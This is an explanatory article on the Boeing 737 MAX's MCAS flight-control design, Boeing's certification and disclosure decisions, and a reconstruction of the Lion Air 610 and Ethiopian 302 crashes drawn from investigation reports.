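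MCAS also moved the stabilizer quickly. Lemme reports at Satcom Guru that MCAS used the faster motor speed normally reserved for flaps-out flight, which tripled the rate. Ordinary automatic trim with the flaps up runs at 0.09 degrees per second, so the tripled rate is 0.27 degrees per second, and a full 2.5-degree command takes about 9.3 seconds. This is consistent with the flight recorder data. According to the NTSB, the first automatic command lasted about 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight and 9 seconds on the Ethiopian flight.

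A pilot could stop or reverse MCAS at any point by pressing the thumb switches. However, releasing them reset MCAS. With a sensor stuck at a high reading, the sequence went like this:

1. MCAS trimmed nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees.
2. A pilot pressed the thumb switches nose-up, which stopped any MCAS movement still under way and began to reverse it.
3. The pilot released the switches.
4. Five seconds later, MCAS began another nose-down command.

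The FAA notes that any press of the thumb switches, however short, could lead to another MCAS command, and that each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. A pilot who corrected the trim in short bursts could therefore get many commands, instead of the one they would get by leaving the switches alone.

Thumb-switch trim was slower than MCAS. At 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up, a pilot had to hold the switches for 12.5 seconds to undo a full command that took MCAS 9.3 seconds. If the stabilizer starts at 5 trim units and the pilot corrects for only three seconds after the first command, MCAS takes it to 2.5 units, the pilot brings it back to 3.1, and the next command takes it to 0.6, close to the nose-down end of its travel. Pilots could keep up if they trimmed until the column force disappeared, but those who used short bursts, as they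 might on a normal flight, would fall further behind with each cycle.

Lemme told the Seattle Times that MCAS "had full authority to move the stabilizer the full amount", as AVweb's *MCAS Certification Flawed* reported. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each command separately, and there was no limit on the total.

### Why pulling the column did not stop MCAS

The NG's column cutout switch would have blocked MCAS commands. MCAS was meant to act when the pilot was pulling hard, and pulling hard would have moved the column to the aft cutout position.

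On Satcom Guru, Lemme traces Boeing's solution through the circuits, though he gathered his MAX diagrams from various websites and warns that they may contain errors or differ between aircraft. When MCAS activated, the flight control computer sent a signal that did not exist on the NG. This signal operated a relay in the column switching module, which selected the faster motor speed and let the nose-down command bypass the aft column switch.

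Boeing kept the switch. It still blocked nose-down commands from the thumb switches and from ordinary automatic trim, including Speed Trim. The bypass was active only while MCAS was commanding trim. This was little help to a pilot facing repeated false commands, because between them there was no nose-down command for the switch to block. When the next false command began, the relay bypassed the switch again, even if the pilot had the column all the way back.

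Pulling the column still raised the elevator and countered MCAS's effect on pitch. But the mistrim kept growing while the pilot pulled, until MCAS finished its command or someone used another control.

Lemme argues that removing this protection would make some pilots slower to respond to an MCAS malfunction and so worsen the mistrim. His reasoning is persuasive, because a MAX pilot could no longer stop the stabilizer just by reacting to a falling nose. The pilot had to realize the stabilizer was moving and then choose a control that would stop it. Lemme also writes that augmentation systems "should have an off switch", and that the only one on the MAX was the stabilizer cutout, which also disabled the pilots' electric trim.

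In Lemme's reading of the design, MCAS needed the bypass to do its job. Boeing defended MCAS to the House committee by pointing to the controls that pilots still had. It said that during development its technical experts and pilots had considered repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor, and had concluded that crews could manage it with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures".

Boeing had handled a similar conflict differently on the NG. It made the column heavier near a stall but left the cutout in place, so the aircraft could trim against a pull and the pilot could still stop the trim. That solution would have been awkward for MCAS, which had to keep working through a deliberate hard pull in a test manoeuvre.

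The first version of MCAS was also easier to override. Boeing built it for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the two versions differed in four main respects:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX, as delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
| Commands | One per activation | Repeated after each reset |
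| Power to push the nose down | Limited, easier to counteract | Up to 2.5 degrees per command |
| Pilot pulls the column | Deactivates MCAS | Does not stop an MCAS command |

The committee based this comparison on a March 2019 Air Force factsheet and reports in Air Force Magazine and the Wall Street Journal. These are reasonable sources for the general design, but the committee does not say how far a tanker pilot had to pull or how long MCAS then stayed off. It also does not explain how the tanker's MCAS could serve its purpose if a pull switched it off. The two aircraft may have had different handling problems. The comparison is therefore strongest on the second sensor and the single command, which did not depend on whether MCAS had to operate against the pilot's pull.

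### Two cutout switches with the same function

The NG's two cutout switches disabled electric and automatic trim separately. On the MAX, Boeing relabelled them PRI (primary) and B/U (backup) and rewired them so that either one stopped both kinds of trim.

In Lemme's diagrams, the 28-volt supply for the pilots' trim runs through both cutout switches in series. Opening either one cuts the signals from the thumb switches and removes power from the trim motor. A crew who used the cutout switches as instructed would therefore stop MCAS but also lose electric trim, leaving them only the trim wheel.

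Boeing explained the change in May 2019, after both accidents, in a statement reported in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (Baker and Gates, 2019). The company said its procedures had historically called for pilots to use both switches. The new wiring made the switches' function match the procedure. Boeing kept two switches "for commonality of the crew interface", meaning the cockpit would stay familiar to pilots of earlier 737s. KUOW's *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says* carried a similar statement and also reported that the switches were physically inseparable on the MAX, but Lemme's diagrams show two switches that work individually.

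This explains why Boeing thought the change was harmless, but not what Boeing gained from it. The old wiring also worked with the procedure, since throwing both NG switches stopped all electric trim. Neither news report cites a design document from the time that gives a reason for the change. One possible benefit is that a crew could still stop the motor if one switch failed, which would fit the labels "primary" and "backup". A reader of Lemme's site suggested this, but Boeing did not mention it in either statement.

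Lemme told Baker and Gates that the rewiring seemed "like change for change's sake". With the old wiring, he argued, Boeing could have told pilots after the Lion Air crash to turn off only automatic trim and keep using their thumb switches. He said he had no doubt this would have saved the Ethiopian flight. His general point is sound, because the crew could have used the motor to correct the mistrim without reactivating MCAS. But this would have required Boeing to write a new procedure and the crew to choose the correct switch.

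Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, defended having one simple action. He told Baker and Gates that pilots pulling on the column with 80 to 100 pounds of force are poor at troubleshooting, and that asking them to choose which switch to use would add complexity. Moss has a good case for a classic runaway caused by a faulty motor, where the crew needs to cut all power, but a weaker one for MCAS, where the motor and the thumb switches still worked and a computer sent the false command.

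The FAA's list of differences between the NG and the MAX described the change to the cutout panel only as new "nomenclature", according to Baker and Gates. A pilot moving to the MAX would learn from the list that the labels had changed, but not that the switches worked differently.

### How quickly pilots had to respond

Boeing had kept the flaps-up trim rate slow because certification tests allow a pilot three seconds to react. MCAS tripled the mistrim that could build up in that time. The table shows what happens if nobody interrupts the trim, and how long a pilot must then hold the thumb switches to undo the MCAS movement:

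| Time before the pilot responds | Ordinary automatic trim, flaps up | MCAS | Thumb-switch time to undo MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.27 degrees | 0.81 degrees | 4.1 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 0.36 degrees | 1.08 degrees | 5.4 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0.90 degrees | 2.5 degrees | 12.5 seconds |

The 2016 redesign made the pilot's response time much more important. Under the original 0.6-degree limit, a false command at this rate would have ended after 2.2 seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond at three seconds, so a slower response would not have made the command larger. After the redesign, the stabilizer kept moving for six seconds beyond that three-second point.

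Boeing classified the danger of a false MCAS command by its estimated effect on the aircraft and crew, using four classes: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. For normal flight, Boeing rated a false command up to the system's maximum as "major". The NTSB explains that this class covers failures that should be rare and that might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The class also determined how much protection the design needed. According to the House committee, Boeing's rating was not severe enough to require redundant features such as a second sensor.

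BNN Bloomberg, relaying a Seattle Times investigation, reported that the safety analysis rated an MCAS failure "hazardous", one class above "major". The ratings probably differ because Boeing's internal documents used "hazardous" for a failure in a wind-up turn and "major" for one in normal flight.

The "major" rating depended on several assumptions about pilots. Boeing assumed that they would recognize unwanted trim and override it with the controls, then immediately trim away the column force and follow the memorized checklist if necessary. It assumed that recognizing and overriding the trim would take no exceptional skill or strength. Boeing concluded that pilots could return to level flight using either the elevator alone or the stabilizer trim. It also expected them to recognize "continuous" nose-down trim as a runaway. But MCAS trimmed for up to nine seconds, stopped, and started again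 after the pilot had corrected it, so it did not closely match the failure in the checklist.

FAA guidance allowed Boeing to make such assumptions. The committee says the guidance presumed that pilots would recognize a runaway and complete the response within four seconds, while the Joint Authorities Technical Review refers to a reaction time of three seconds. The figures may differ because one includes the time needed to recognize the runaway. The review team found no studies supporting the guidance. It wrote that accidents show pilots may take much longer to recognize and respond to a malfunction, and that three seconds "may not be appropriate".

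As early as November 2012, Boeing had evidence that pilots could be slow to respond. An engineer emailed colleagues about simulator tests in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn. One pilot, working with the other crew member, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether training would make pilots fast enough, or whether Boeing should use the higher rating on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

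Boeing kept the "hazardous" rating for this manoeuvre, and that rating assumed training and teamwork. It repeated the result in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, noting that in the slow case the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. At least four Boeing employees authorized to do certification work for the FAA prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of these documents. Boeing told the committee it could find no record of sharing them with the FAA, and the committee found no specific rule that required Boeing to share them.

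The test showed that the safety rating could change by a full class if a pilot took ten seconds to react instead of four. This result is important because it came from a Boeing test pilot in a simulator, who had more reason to expect a stabilizer failure than an airline pilot with no warning. The test does not prove that a ten-second delay would be fatal after an ordinary takeoff, because the pilots were in a tight turn outside normal flight and the stabilizer kept moving until they reacted. Boeing also did not use these tests to assess recovery from a mistrimmed dive.

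### The warnings missing from the simulator

When Boeing tested pilots' responses to false MCAS commands, it moved the simulator's stabilizer at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the response to the trim movement, whatever its cause, so it did not simulate the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor.

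In a real aircraft, that failure would also cause other problems. A false high reading could activate the stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn of a stall, and trigger alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Each warning could lead the crew to a different checklist before they noticed the stabilizer. In the simulator, the only obvious problem was the stabilizer movement that Boeing wanted the pilots to find.

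In its September 2019 report, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. On the two accident flights and the Lion Air flight before them, no crew responded as the safety assessment had assumed. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and did not run its own experiment, so it could not measure how much delay the alerts caused. The report still showed that Boeing had tested an easier situation than the one a sensor failure would create.

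The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other airliner manufacturers to reassess their assumptions about pilots' responses, taking all the possible alerts into account, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. It also called for validated methods of testing pilots' responses and for cockpit systems to help crews identify the most urgent action. The following month, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told a Senate committee in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2019) that regulators were still using the same certification process for new aircraft.

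Boeing also did less testing of pilots because it certified the MAX as a version of an existing aircraft. According to HeraldNet, a Boeing whistleblower, Ewbank, wrote that the company had to evaluate only the cockpit systems that had changed from the NG, and so missed a chance to study reaction times. MCAS was new, but pilots would counter it with the familiar trim wheel, thumb switches and column. Evaluating only the new parts could miss how MCAS and these controls worked together.

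### Boeing's engineers ask about repeated commands

Boeing engineers identified both MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands before the MAX entered service. In December 2015, an engineer who also did certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor "or is there some checking that occurs?" In June 2016, another engineer answered a similar question by saying that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty. This was wrong because MCAS could not compare the two sensors.

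That same month, a test pilot flying at low speed found that MCAS kept removing the trim he put in. The engineer who had asked about the sensor examined the flight data and recommended a formal review. A colleague answered that it was not a safety problem, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input", and added that pilots might over time "find themselves in a large mistrim".

Minutes of a meeting on 22 June 2016, published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, record that MCAS "would take out whatever trim was input". The participants decided to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS activated, so that it would interfere less during certification flights. They also discussed a falsely high angle-of-attack reading, but concluded that other systems would be reacting too and that MCAS was "small in comparison". They saw no need for a redesign or further flight tests.

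The group's higher threshold made MCAS activate closer to a stall when the sensor worked, which fixed the inconvenience for test pilots. It did not protect against a sensor stuck at a reading well above any reasonable threshold, the failure that had prompted the engineer's earlier question.

Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated false activation and judged it "no worse than single unintended MCAS activation". That judgment holds only if the pilot removes all the mistrim before the next command. If the pilot removes only part of it, each cycle starts further out of trim and leaves less elevator travel in reserve. According to the committee, Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that two uncorrected MCAS commands made the column too heavy to move. Boeing also acknowledged that it had recorded its reasoning in a meeting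 summary, not in the formal certification documents.

Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He also did not know about the ten-second simulator result. Individual engineers had found the main weaknesses, but Teal told committee staff that the engineers working on the MAX reported to the heads of their own engineering groups, not directly to him.

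### What regulators and pilots learned about MCAS

In 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", according to meeting minutes that the committee obtained. They agreed to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe the function externally as an addition to the Speed Trim System. Boeing wanted NG pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training, and new systems could make this harder.

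Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee in 2020 that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. It also said that it had told regulators it had expanded MCAS to lower speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version in flight tests. In March 2019, Boeing had said that the FAA considered MCAS's "final configuration and operating parameters" during certification, as Gates, Miletich and colleagues reported.

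The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that the FAA knew about MCAS, but found that the information was fragmented and went to disconnected groups. Some certification documents omitted the system's expansion to lower speeds and did not clearly explain its sensor inputs or the limits of its authority to FAA engineers. The review team thought that Boeing should have presented MCAS as new because it differed so much from the tanker's version. If the FAA had known the full details, it would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document for working through an unusual design question. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers for the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS. The team believed that one on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

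A later FAA review, which the agency never finalized, found gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no violations of FAA rules. Both findings can be true, because an FAA engineer could have known that MCAS existed, and Boeing could have met the formal requirements, without anyone at the FAA examining what would happen if one sensor failed and MCAS kept resetting while a pilot pulled on the column.

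Pilots received even less information about MCAS. In 2012 Boeing considered adding an MCAS warning light, but decided to use the existing Speed Trim failure light. The proposed light would have shown only that MCAS had failed to activate, not that it had activated falsely, but pilots would have learned from it that the system existed. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

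Not telling pilots about MCAS made it harder for them to recognize a false command from it. Indonesian investigators thought a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, and Malindo Air, a Malaysian airline, began flying passengers in it that May. Most of its pilots did not know that MCAS existed, or that it could keep moving the stabilizer while they pulled the column back.

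## Lion Air, October 2018: two flights and the instructions that followed

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX made two flights in a row with the same false angle-of-attack reading. On the first, flight 043, the crew threw the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta. The crew of flight 610 repeatedly reversed MCAS with the thumb switches but never threw the cutout switches, and the plane crashed. The main account of both flights is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT).

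### A sensor that read 21 degrees too high

The aircraft had been in service for less than three months. From 26 October, the captain's airspeed and altitude readings kept disappearing from his display, and on 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement was a used unit that a Florida workshop had repaired. It read about 21 degrees higher than the sensor on the right.

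Investigators who visited the workshop found that one of its measuring instruments had a "relative" mode. Leaving the instrument in this mode could introduce a constant error into a sensor that would still pass the workshop's tests. The check after installation should have caught the error. Boeing and the NTSB later tried the same check on a sensor set about 33 degrees out, and it failed the check. The Denpasar engineer had not recorded the readings, and photographs offered as proof of the check showed a different aircraft.

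The pilots had no direct indication that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant to include an AOA DISAGREE alert on every MAX, but the software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Lion Air was not among the roughly 20 percent of airlines that had. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a 2020 software update.

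MCAS normally alternated between the sensors but went back to the left one whenever the aircraft powered up, which probably explains why it used the faulty sensor on both flights.

### Flight 043: the crew reaches the cutout switches

The captain of flight 043 knew about the new sensor and mentioned it in his briefing. He took off from Denpasar on the evening of 28 October with 182 passengers. An off-duty first officer qualified on the MAX rode in the cockpit's spare seat.

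The stick shaker started just after liftoff and continued until landing, about 96 minutes later. At about 400 feet, the captain saw an alert that the two airspeed displays disagreed. He held the nose at 15 degrees, kept takeoff thrust and handed control to the first officer. He then compared both displays with the standby instrument and concluded that his own was wrong. With the first officer flying on a reliable display, the captain could look for the cause.

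The stabilizer trouble began after the crew retracted the flaps and the autopilot disengaged. As the captain looked down to get the checklists, the third pilot told him that the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to raise the nose. The first officer replied that the column was heavy, and the captain told him to retrim. The captain then made an urgency call to air traffic control, citing instrument failure, so he had probably not yet identified the stabilizer as the problem.

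The captain then noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After the third time, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided this was a runaway stabilizer and moved the switches to CUTOUT. The flight recorder shows that the trim stopped at about 10,000 feet, 2 minutes and 22 seconds after the urgency call. The FAA's guidance had allowed four seconds for this response.

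A few minutes later, the captain moved the switches back to NORMAL. The nose-down trim resumed almost immediately, so he returned them to CUTOUT and left them there until after landing.

KNKT credits the captain with recognizing the runaway. It records that the third pilot noticed the dive while the captain was looking away. The third pilot later asked about returning to Denpasar. The captain also had him watch the flight path, listen to the radio, make sure nobody skipped a checklist item, and calculate landing figures.

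According to KNKT, the crew could fly the aircraft normally after the cutout and trim it with the wheel. Its narrative does not give the airspeed or the stabilizer position when the captain threw the switches. The mistrim was probably small, because the first officer had been correcting it with the thumb switches and the aircraft was climbing. The crew also used electric trim several more times while the switches were back at NORMAL, at about 17,000 feet. The recorder shows the crew trimming with the wheel from about six minutes after the first cutout. With the stabilizer near balance, the wheel would have been fairly easy to turn.

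The captain did not report what had worked. In the aircraft's log, he recorded the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the column's artificial feel. He left out the stick shaker, the trim runaway and the cutout switches, which he had returned to NORMAL after landing. In a separate safety report, he wrote that the Speed Trim System was "running to the wrong direction", so he had mistaken MCAS for a system he knew. The safety department acknowledged this report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after flight 610 crashed.

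Overnight, an engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines behind the captain's instruments and cleaned an electrical connector on the elevator feel computer. Neither job could fix the sensor. The engineer released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m.

### Flight 610: the thumb switches against MCAS

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. on 29 October with the captain flying and the first officer handling the radio and checklists. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, followed by the same alerts as on the previous flight. Before departure, the cockpit voice recorder had picked up no discussion of the earlier faults in the log.

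The first MCAS command began at 6:22:33, when the flaps were fully up. It moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 trim units in 10 seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to go back out and trimmed nose-up for five seconds, which brought the stabilizer to 4.7 units. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.

MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended, so by extending them the crew had disabled a system they did not know existed. It stayed off for more than two and a half minutes. The crew then raised the flaps, again with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed at 6:25:27.

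From then until the captain asked the first officer to take over, MCAS trimmed nose-down 21 times, or about once every 15 seconds. Each time, a pilot trimmed back nose-up. This was usually the captain, but in a few cases KNKT does not identify the pilot. By the timings in the report, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for about 96 seconds in total, and the pilots moved it nose-up for about 120. At 0.27 degrees per second for MCAS and 0.2 for the thumb switches, that is roughly 26 units down and 25 up. The stabilizer was moving for about two-thirds of this period.

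The table compares three of the captain's cycles with the four complete cycles after the first officer took control:

| MCAS command starts | Pilot flying | MCAS trims nose-down | Pilot trims nose-up | Last recorded position in the cycle | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:25:40 | Captain | 6 seconds | 8 seconds | 6.27 units | |
| 6:28:44 | Captain | 4 seconds | 6 seconds | 5.7 units | |
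| 6:30:18 | Captain | 6 seconds | 9 seconds | 5.5 units | |
| 6:31:00 | First officer | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 units | |
| 6:31:15 | First officer | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.4 units | 65 pounds |
| 6:31:27 | First officer | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 6:31:43 | First officer | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

Each time the captain used electric trim, it stopped MCAS, reversed the stabilizer's movement and usually brought the stabilizer back above 5 units, where he could control the altitude. But MCAS reset whenever he released the trim switch, so he had to repeat the correction four times a minute to keep the aircraft flying.

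His corrections also repeatedly brought the aircraft close to balance. If either pilot had thrown the cutout switches just after one of them, the crew could probably have managed the aircraft with the trim wheel, as on flight 043. But the crew never identified a runaway stabilizer.

The crew were focused on the airspeed. The captain had asked for the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, which the first officer had trouble finding. One step required them to compare the airspeed displays once the aircraft was "in trim and stabilized", but MCAS kept moving it out of trim. The displays also differed by only about 15 knots, and the checklist defined a reading as unreliable if it was more than 20 knots from the expected value. The crew therefore couldn't finish the checklist, and finishing it would not have led them to the stabilizer.

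Air traffic control added to the crew's workload by giving them eight heading instructions after they reported a flight control problem. The crew had not declared an emergency, and the controller's procedures did not list a flight control problem as one. The first officer answered most of the calls while reading the checklist, so he was not following the flight path or the captain's trimming.

### The last minute

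At 6:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take control for a while. The first officer trimmed nose-up for three seconds, which brought the stabilizer to 5.4 units, and at 6:30:54 said he had control. The recording ended at 6:31:54.

In that minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds, not counting a final command that was still running when the recording stopped. The first officer trimmed nose-up for 10 seconds. His corrections were too short, so each new command started with the stabilizer further nose-down. He tried to hold the nose up by pulling on his column, and the force eventually reached 103 pounds. US and Indonesian certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a short pull with both hands and 10 pounds for a long pull.

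The false sensor reading may have directly caused some of this heaviness in the controls. The first officer had twice called out the artificial feel system warning, which comes on when the extra force the 737 adds near a stall lasts more than 30 seconds.

On a 737 NG, pulling the control column back this hard should have stopped the trim. MCAS bypassed the column cutout, so each time it commanded trim, the stabilizer kept moving until the command finished or the pilot pressed his thumb trim switches.

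When the stabilizer reached about 1.5 units, the aircraft began to descend rapidly. The first officer said twice that it was flying down. The captain, who was talking to the controller about altitude, replied that it was OK. Ten seconds later, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

KNKT concluded that the captain's training or experience had taught him to keep trimming until the aircraft was back in balance, while the first officer's had not. Instructors had noted that the first officer had difficulty flying manually and finding the right checklist. Lion Air had dealt with such problems through extra briefings or rehearsal, which KNKT judged ineffective.

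The handover also left the first officer badly prepared, because the captain did not mention the heavy column or how much he had been trimming. KNKT could not tell whether the captain was unaware of how much he was trimming, was too busy, or assumed that the first officer would see the need for himself. Lion Air's procedure required only a short exchange about who had control. A few seconds of trim is a normal response to a small mistrim, and nobody had told the first officer that this mistrim would keep coming back.

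His technique would probably have failed for other pilots too. In December 2018, KNKT's team recreated the accident in Boeing's engineering simulator, using short trim inputs like his. They could not hold altitude by pulling back on the column once the mistrim had built up.

### What the first flight seemed to prove

The FAA inferred from flight 043 that an average crew could handle the failure without having been warned about it. Some evidence supports this. Nobody had told the 043 crew about MCAS, and the captain blamed the wrong system, but he still stopped MCAS with a checklist that every 737 pilot learns. A pilot therefore did not need to understand MCAS to disable it. In the December simulator sessions, pilots could also control the aircraft as long as they countered MCAS with the thumb switches, and the runaway stabilizer checklist solved the problem.

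However, the crew of flight 043 had advantages that an average crew facing a surprise would not. Three qualified pilots were in the cockpit, and the captain knew that an engineer had just installed the sensor that turned out to be faulty. He had also given control to the first officer before the nose-down trim began, so he could watch what happened each time the first officer released the thumb switches. Even so, the crew took more than two minutes after the urgency call to reach the cutout switches.

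The inference can be checked against Flight 610, which involved the same aircraft, the same fault and a crew that also did not know about MCAS. The captain was flying and the first officer was reading a checklist, so neither was free to study the stabilizer, and they did not recover. The captain handled MCAS well enough to keep control for more than five minutes, but he did not recognize the runaway either. The first officer's training record does not explain this earlier part of the flight, though it might suggest that the crew was below average.

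Two flights are too few to estimate how often crews would succeed, but only one of the two crews recovered, and it had an extra pilot. That was weak evidence that an average crew could cope. The FAA also assumed that using the cutout would end the problem. The crew of flight 043 flew with the manual trim wheel after a cutout near balance, which didn't show that a crew could turn the wheel after a cutout with a large mistrim.

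### The bulletin and the emergency directive

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin for the pilots' operations manual on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, according to AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018). Airlines had three days to add the new instructions to their manuals and could keep flying the aircraft, according to AVweb's *Emergency AD Issued On B737 Max*.

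The FAA warned in its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) that one false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, which could lead to "significant altitude loss, and possible impact with terrain". The FAA based this warning on Boeing's analysis.

Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the existing runaway stabilizer checklist if the stabilizer moved without a command and certain other signs appeared. These included a stick shaker on one side, disagreeing airspeeds or altitudes, and growing nose-down forces on the column. Another was the AOA DISAGREE alert, which most airlines' aircraft could not display. The instructions connected the alerts on both Lion Air flights with the stabilizer, so a crew in the position of flight 610 would have had a reason to stop working on the airspeed problem and use the cutout switches.

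Pilots were also to leave the switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight. This ruled out moving them back to NORMAL, as the captain of flight 043 had done.

Boeing and the FAA told pilots that they could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the switches to CUTOUT. They put this sound advice in a note and worded it as an option, so a pilot could follow the instructions and still throw the switches immediately, with the stabilizer far out of position. Boeing also explained in the bulletin that the nose-down trim could restart five seconds after the pilot released the thumb switches. Together, these points suggest that pilots should trim until the column is light and then throw the switches within five seconds, but neither Boeing nor the FAA made this a required step.

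The instructions warned that pilots might at first need more force on the column, and said that manual trim was available after the cutout. They did not mention that the manual trim wheel could be very hard to turn at high speed with a large mistrim, or explain how to unload the stabilizer. This omission mattered four months later, when the crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 threw the cutout switches with the stabilizer out of trim.

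Neither document named MCAS. Boeing described its behaviour, including nose-down movements of up to 10 seconds that would repeat until the crew used the cutout switches, but attributed it to the "pitch trim system". Boeing also didn't say that this happened only with the flaps up, so pilots did not learn that extending the flaps would stop it, as the crew of flight 610 had unknowingly shown. Boeing named MCAS in a separate message to airlines on 10 November and identified the thumb switches and the cutout switches as the ways to override it.

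Boeing and the FAA also did not disclose in the bulletin or the directive that MCAS bypassed the column cutout. The procedure in the directive even implied that the column cutout still worked. The FAA told pilots to control the aircraft with the column and electric trim, and to use the cutout switches if relaxing the column caused the trim to move. That test makes sense on an NG, where holding the column back stops nose-down trim. On the MAX, a pilot who waited to see whether relaxing the column moved the trim could lose several seconds as the mistrim grew.

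## Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019: cutout with the stabilizer out of trim

Unlike the crew of Lion Air 610, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 used the cutout switches. They flipped the switches 38 seconds after the first false MCAS command, so MCAS could no longer move the stabilizer. But the stabilizer was still more than two units too far nose-down, the aircraft was accelerating, and the first officer could not correct the trim by hand. Two and a half minutes later, the crew switched electric trim back on. MCAS trimmed nose-down again, and the aircraft dived into a field.

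The fullest account is the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Most of its figures agree with the bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019), though some timestamps differ by a second or two. Both reports give times in UTC, which is three hours behind local time.

### From takeoff to the first MCAS command

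The captain was 29 and had flown 8,122 hours, 103 of them in the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had flown 361 hours in total. They took off from Addis Ababa, 7,656 feet above sea level, at 05:38 with the captain flying. The engines settled at about 94 percent N1, the fan speed pilots use to set thrust, and according to the preliminary report the throttles did not move again.

Just after liftoff, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor read about 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his airspeed and altitude displays began to read too low. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, cites the sensor manufacturer's finding that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The Ethiopian investigators searched beside the runway, found neither a bird nor the vane, and argued that the manufacturer had not examined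 possible electrical causes. MCAS would have received the same false reading from either kind of failure.

The captain lowered the nose from 15 degrees to 7 or 8 and tried to engage the autopilot. The first two attempts failed, and the third succeeded about 1,000 feet above the ground. The false sensor data had produced a false minimum speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate towards it. Meanwhile, the stabilizer moved from 5.6 trim units to 4.6.

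The autothrottle failed to reduce thrust from the takeoff setting to the climb setting because the left and right airspeeds disagreed and the flight management computer stopped sending it valid commands. The crew received no alert. The only sign was a small display that still read ARM when it should have changed to N1.

At 05:39:45, the captain called for the flaps to be raised. Eleven seconds later the autopilot disconnected by itself, with the aircraft descending at about 1,400 feet per minute. The flaps reached the up position at 05:40:00, and MCAS began to trim.

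The table combines the two Ethiopian reports. Airspeeds are from the first officer's side, which had a working sensor, and column forces are approximate.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Airspeed | Stabilizer, trim units | Pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds | 267 knots | 4.6 to 2.1 | 90 pounds by the end |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | | 2.1 to 2.3 | |
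| 05:40:22 | MCAS trims nose-down for about 7 seconds | | 2.3 to 0.4 | |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | | 0.4 to 2.3 | |
| 05:40:38 | Crew throws the cutout switches | 332 knots | 2.3 | 80 pounds |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands nose-down trim | | No movement | 80 to 110 pounds |
| 05:41:49 | First officer tries manual trim | Above 340 knots | No nose-up movement | |
| 05:43:11 | Crew makes two brief electric trim inputs | 367 knots | 2.1 to 2.3 | 94 pounds on average since cutout |
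| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for 5 seconds | | 2.3 to 1.0 | 100, falling to 78 pounds |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | 500 knots | About 1 | |

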